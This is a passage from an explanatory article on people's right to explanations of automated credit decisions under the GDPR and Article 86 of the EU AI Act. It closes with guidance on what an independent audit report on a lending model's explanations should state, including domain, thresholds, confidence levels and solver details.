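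The case also shows what an independent check might need. An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted the agency to disclose the customer's data, the formula, the value assigned to each factor and the ranges of data that would receive the same value. With these, the customer could have worked out which changes would have affected her score. The expert also wanted a list of scores that the agency had calculated by the same rule over about a year, so that the explanation could be verified. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that if a company claims that such information contains trade secrets or other people's protected data, it must give the information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see. An authority might therefore be able to run checks that the customer cannot.

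According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the EU's AI Act contains a second right, which lets people demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the act, including systems that assess people's creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, who must consider those effects harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

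A list of "main elements" need not be sufficient for the decision, and the article sets no threshold, confidence level or method of checking. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. For lenders, it will probably matter most when an employee makes the final decision using a system's output, since the GDPR right covers fully automated decisions.

The start date of Article 86 is not entirely clear, but on the wording it has applied since 2 August 2026. The act applies in general from that date, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) notes that the amendments of July 2026 left it unchanged except for provisions with their own dates. The amending regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, postpones only the first three sections of Chapter III for Annex III systems, to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter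 IX.

But the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk. A lender could argue that no system counts as high-risk under Article 86 until those rules apply. An applicant could answer that the article refers to systems "listed in Annex III", and that list already exists. The amended act also exempts operators of high-risk systems that were in use before the Chapter III rules apply, unless the design changes significantly afterward. Public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change, but a private lender that leaves an older system largely unchanged might be exempt from the whole act.

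A lender in the EU therefore can't show that it meets these duties just by reporting a precision of 0.95, or even by supplying a proof. Either could support an explanation, but the applicant must still be able to understand and use that explanation.

### What an audit report should state

An audit report should give enough detail for another auditor to repeat the check. The table shows what that detail could look like for two of the claims above.

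| Item | One applicant's refusal | An advertised approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Five bad records guarantee refusal | An adequate income is enough in at least 95% of cases |
| Domain | All 64 combinations of the six features | Last year's applications with an adequate income |
| Distribution or distance | None; every completion counts | Real applications, each counted once |
| Constraints | None | None added |
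| Threshold | No counterexamples | Precision of at least 0.95 |
| Confidence | Not applicable | 95%; interval from 96.3% to 97.7% |
| Method | Ran the model on both completions | Ran the model on 2,000 applications |

The refusal is easy to check because holding all five records fixed leaves only income free to vary. To show that every record is needed, the auditor can add five queries, each with an adequate income and a different record clean. The lender approves all five.

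For numerical features, the domain should include the permitted ranges and any rounding. The report should state the measure used for any distance, the scale of each feature, and the source and date of any distribution. If the auditor generated artificial inputs, the report should explain how and also give the model's results on real inputs.

For each constraint, the report should specify whether the software enforces it, experts supplied it or a program inferred it from past data. It should also confirm that the explained input satisfies every constraint.

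An audit should record the threshold and the confidence level separately, along with the number of samples and the rule for accepting a result. The number of explanations tested also matters. If an auditor tests 100 bad explanations and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, about five could pass. The auditor can keep the chance of any passing below 5% by lowering the limit for each test to 0.05%, which takes about two and a half times as many samples when no failures occur.

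In describing the method, the auditor should give the exact model version, how they confirmed that the lender uses it, and the solver and its numerical tolerance. If the solver produced a certificate, the auditor should state who checked it. The auditor should report any check that ran out of time as unresolved, and list features that stayed fixed only because a check timed out separately from those with a known counterexample.
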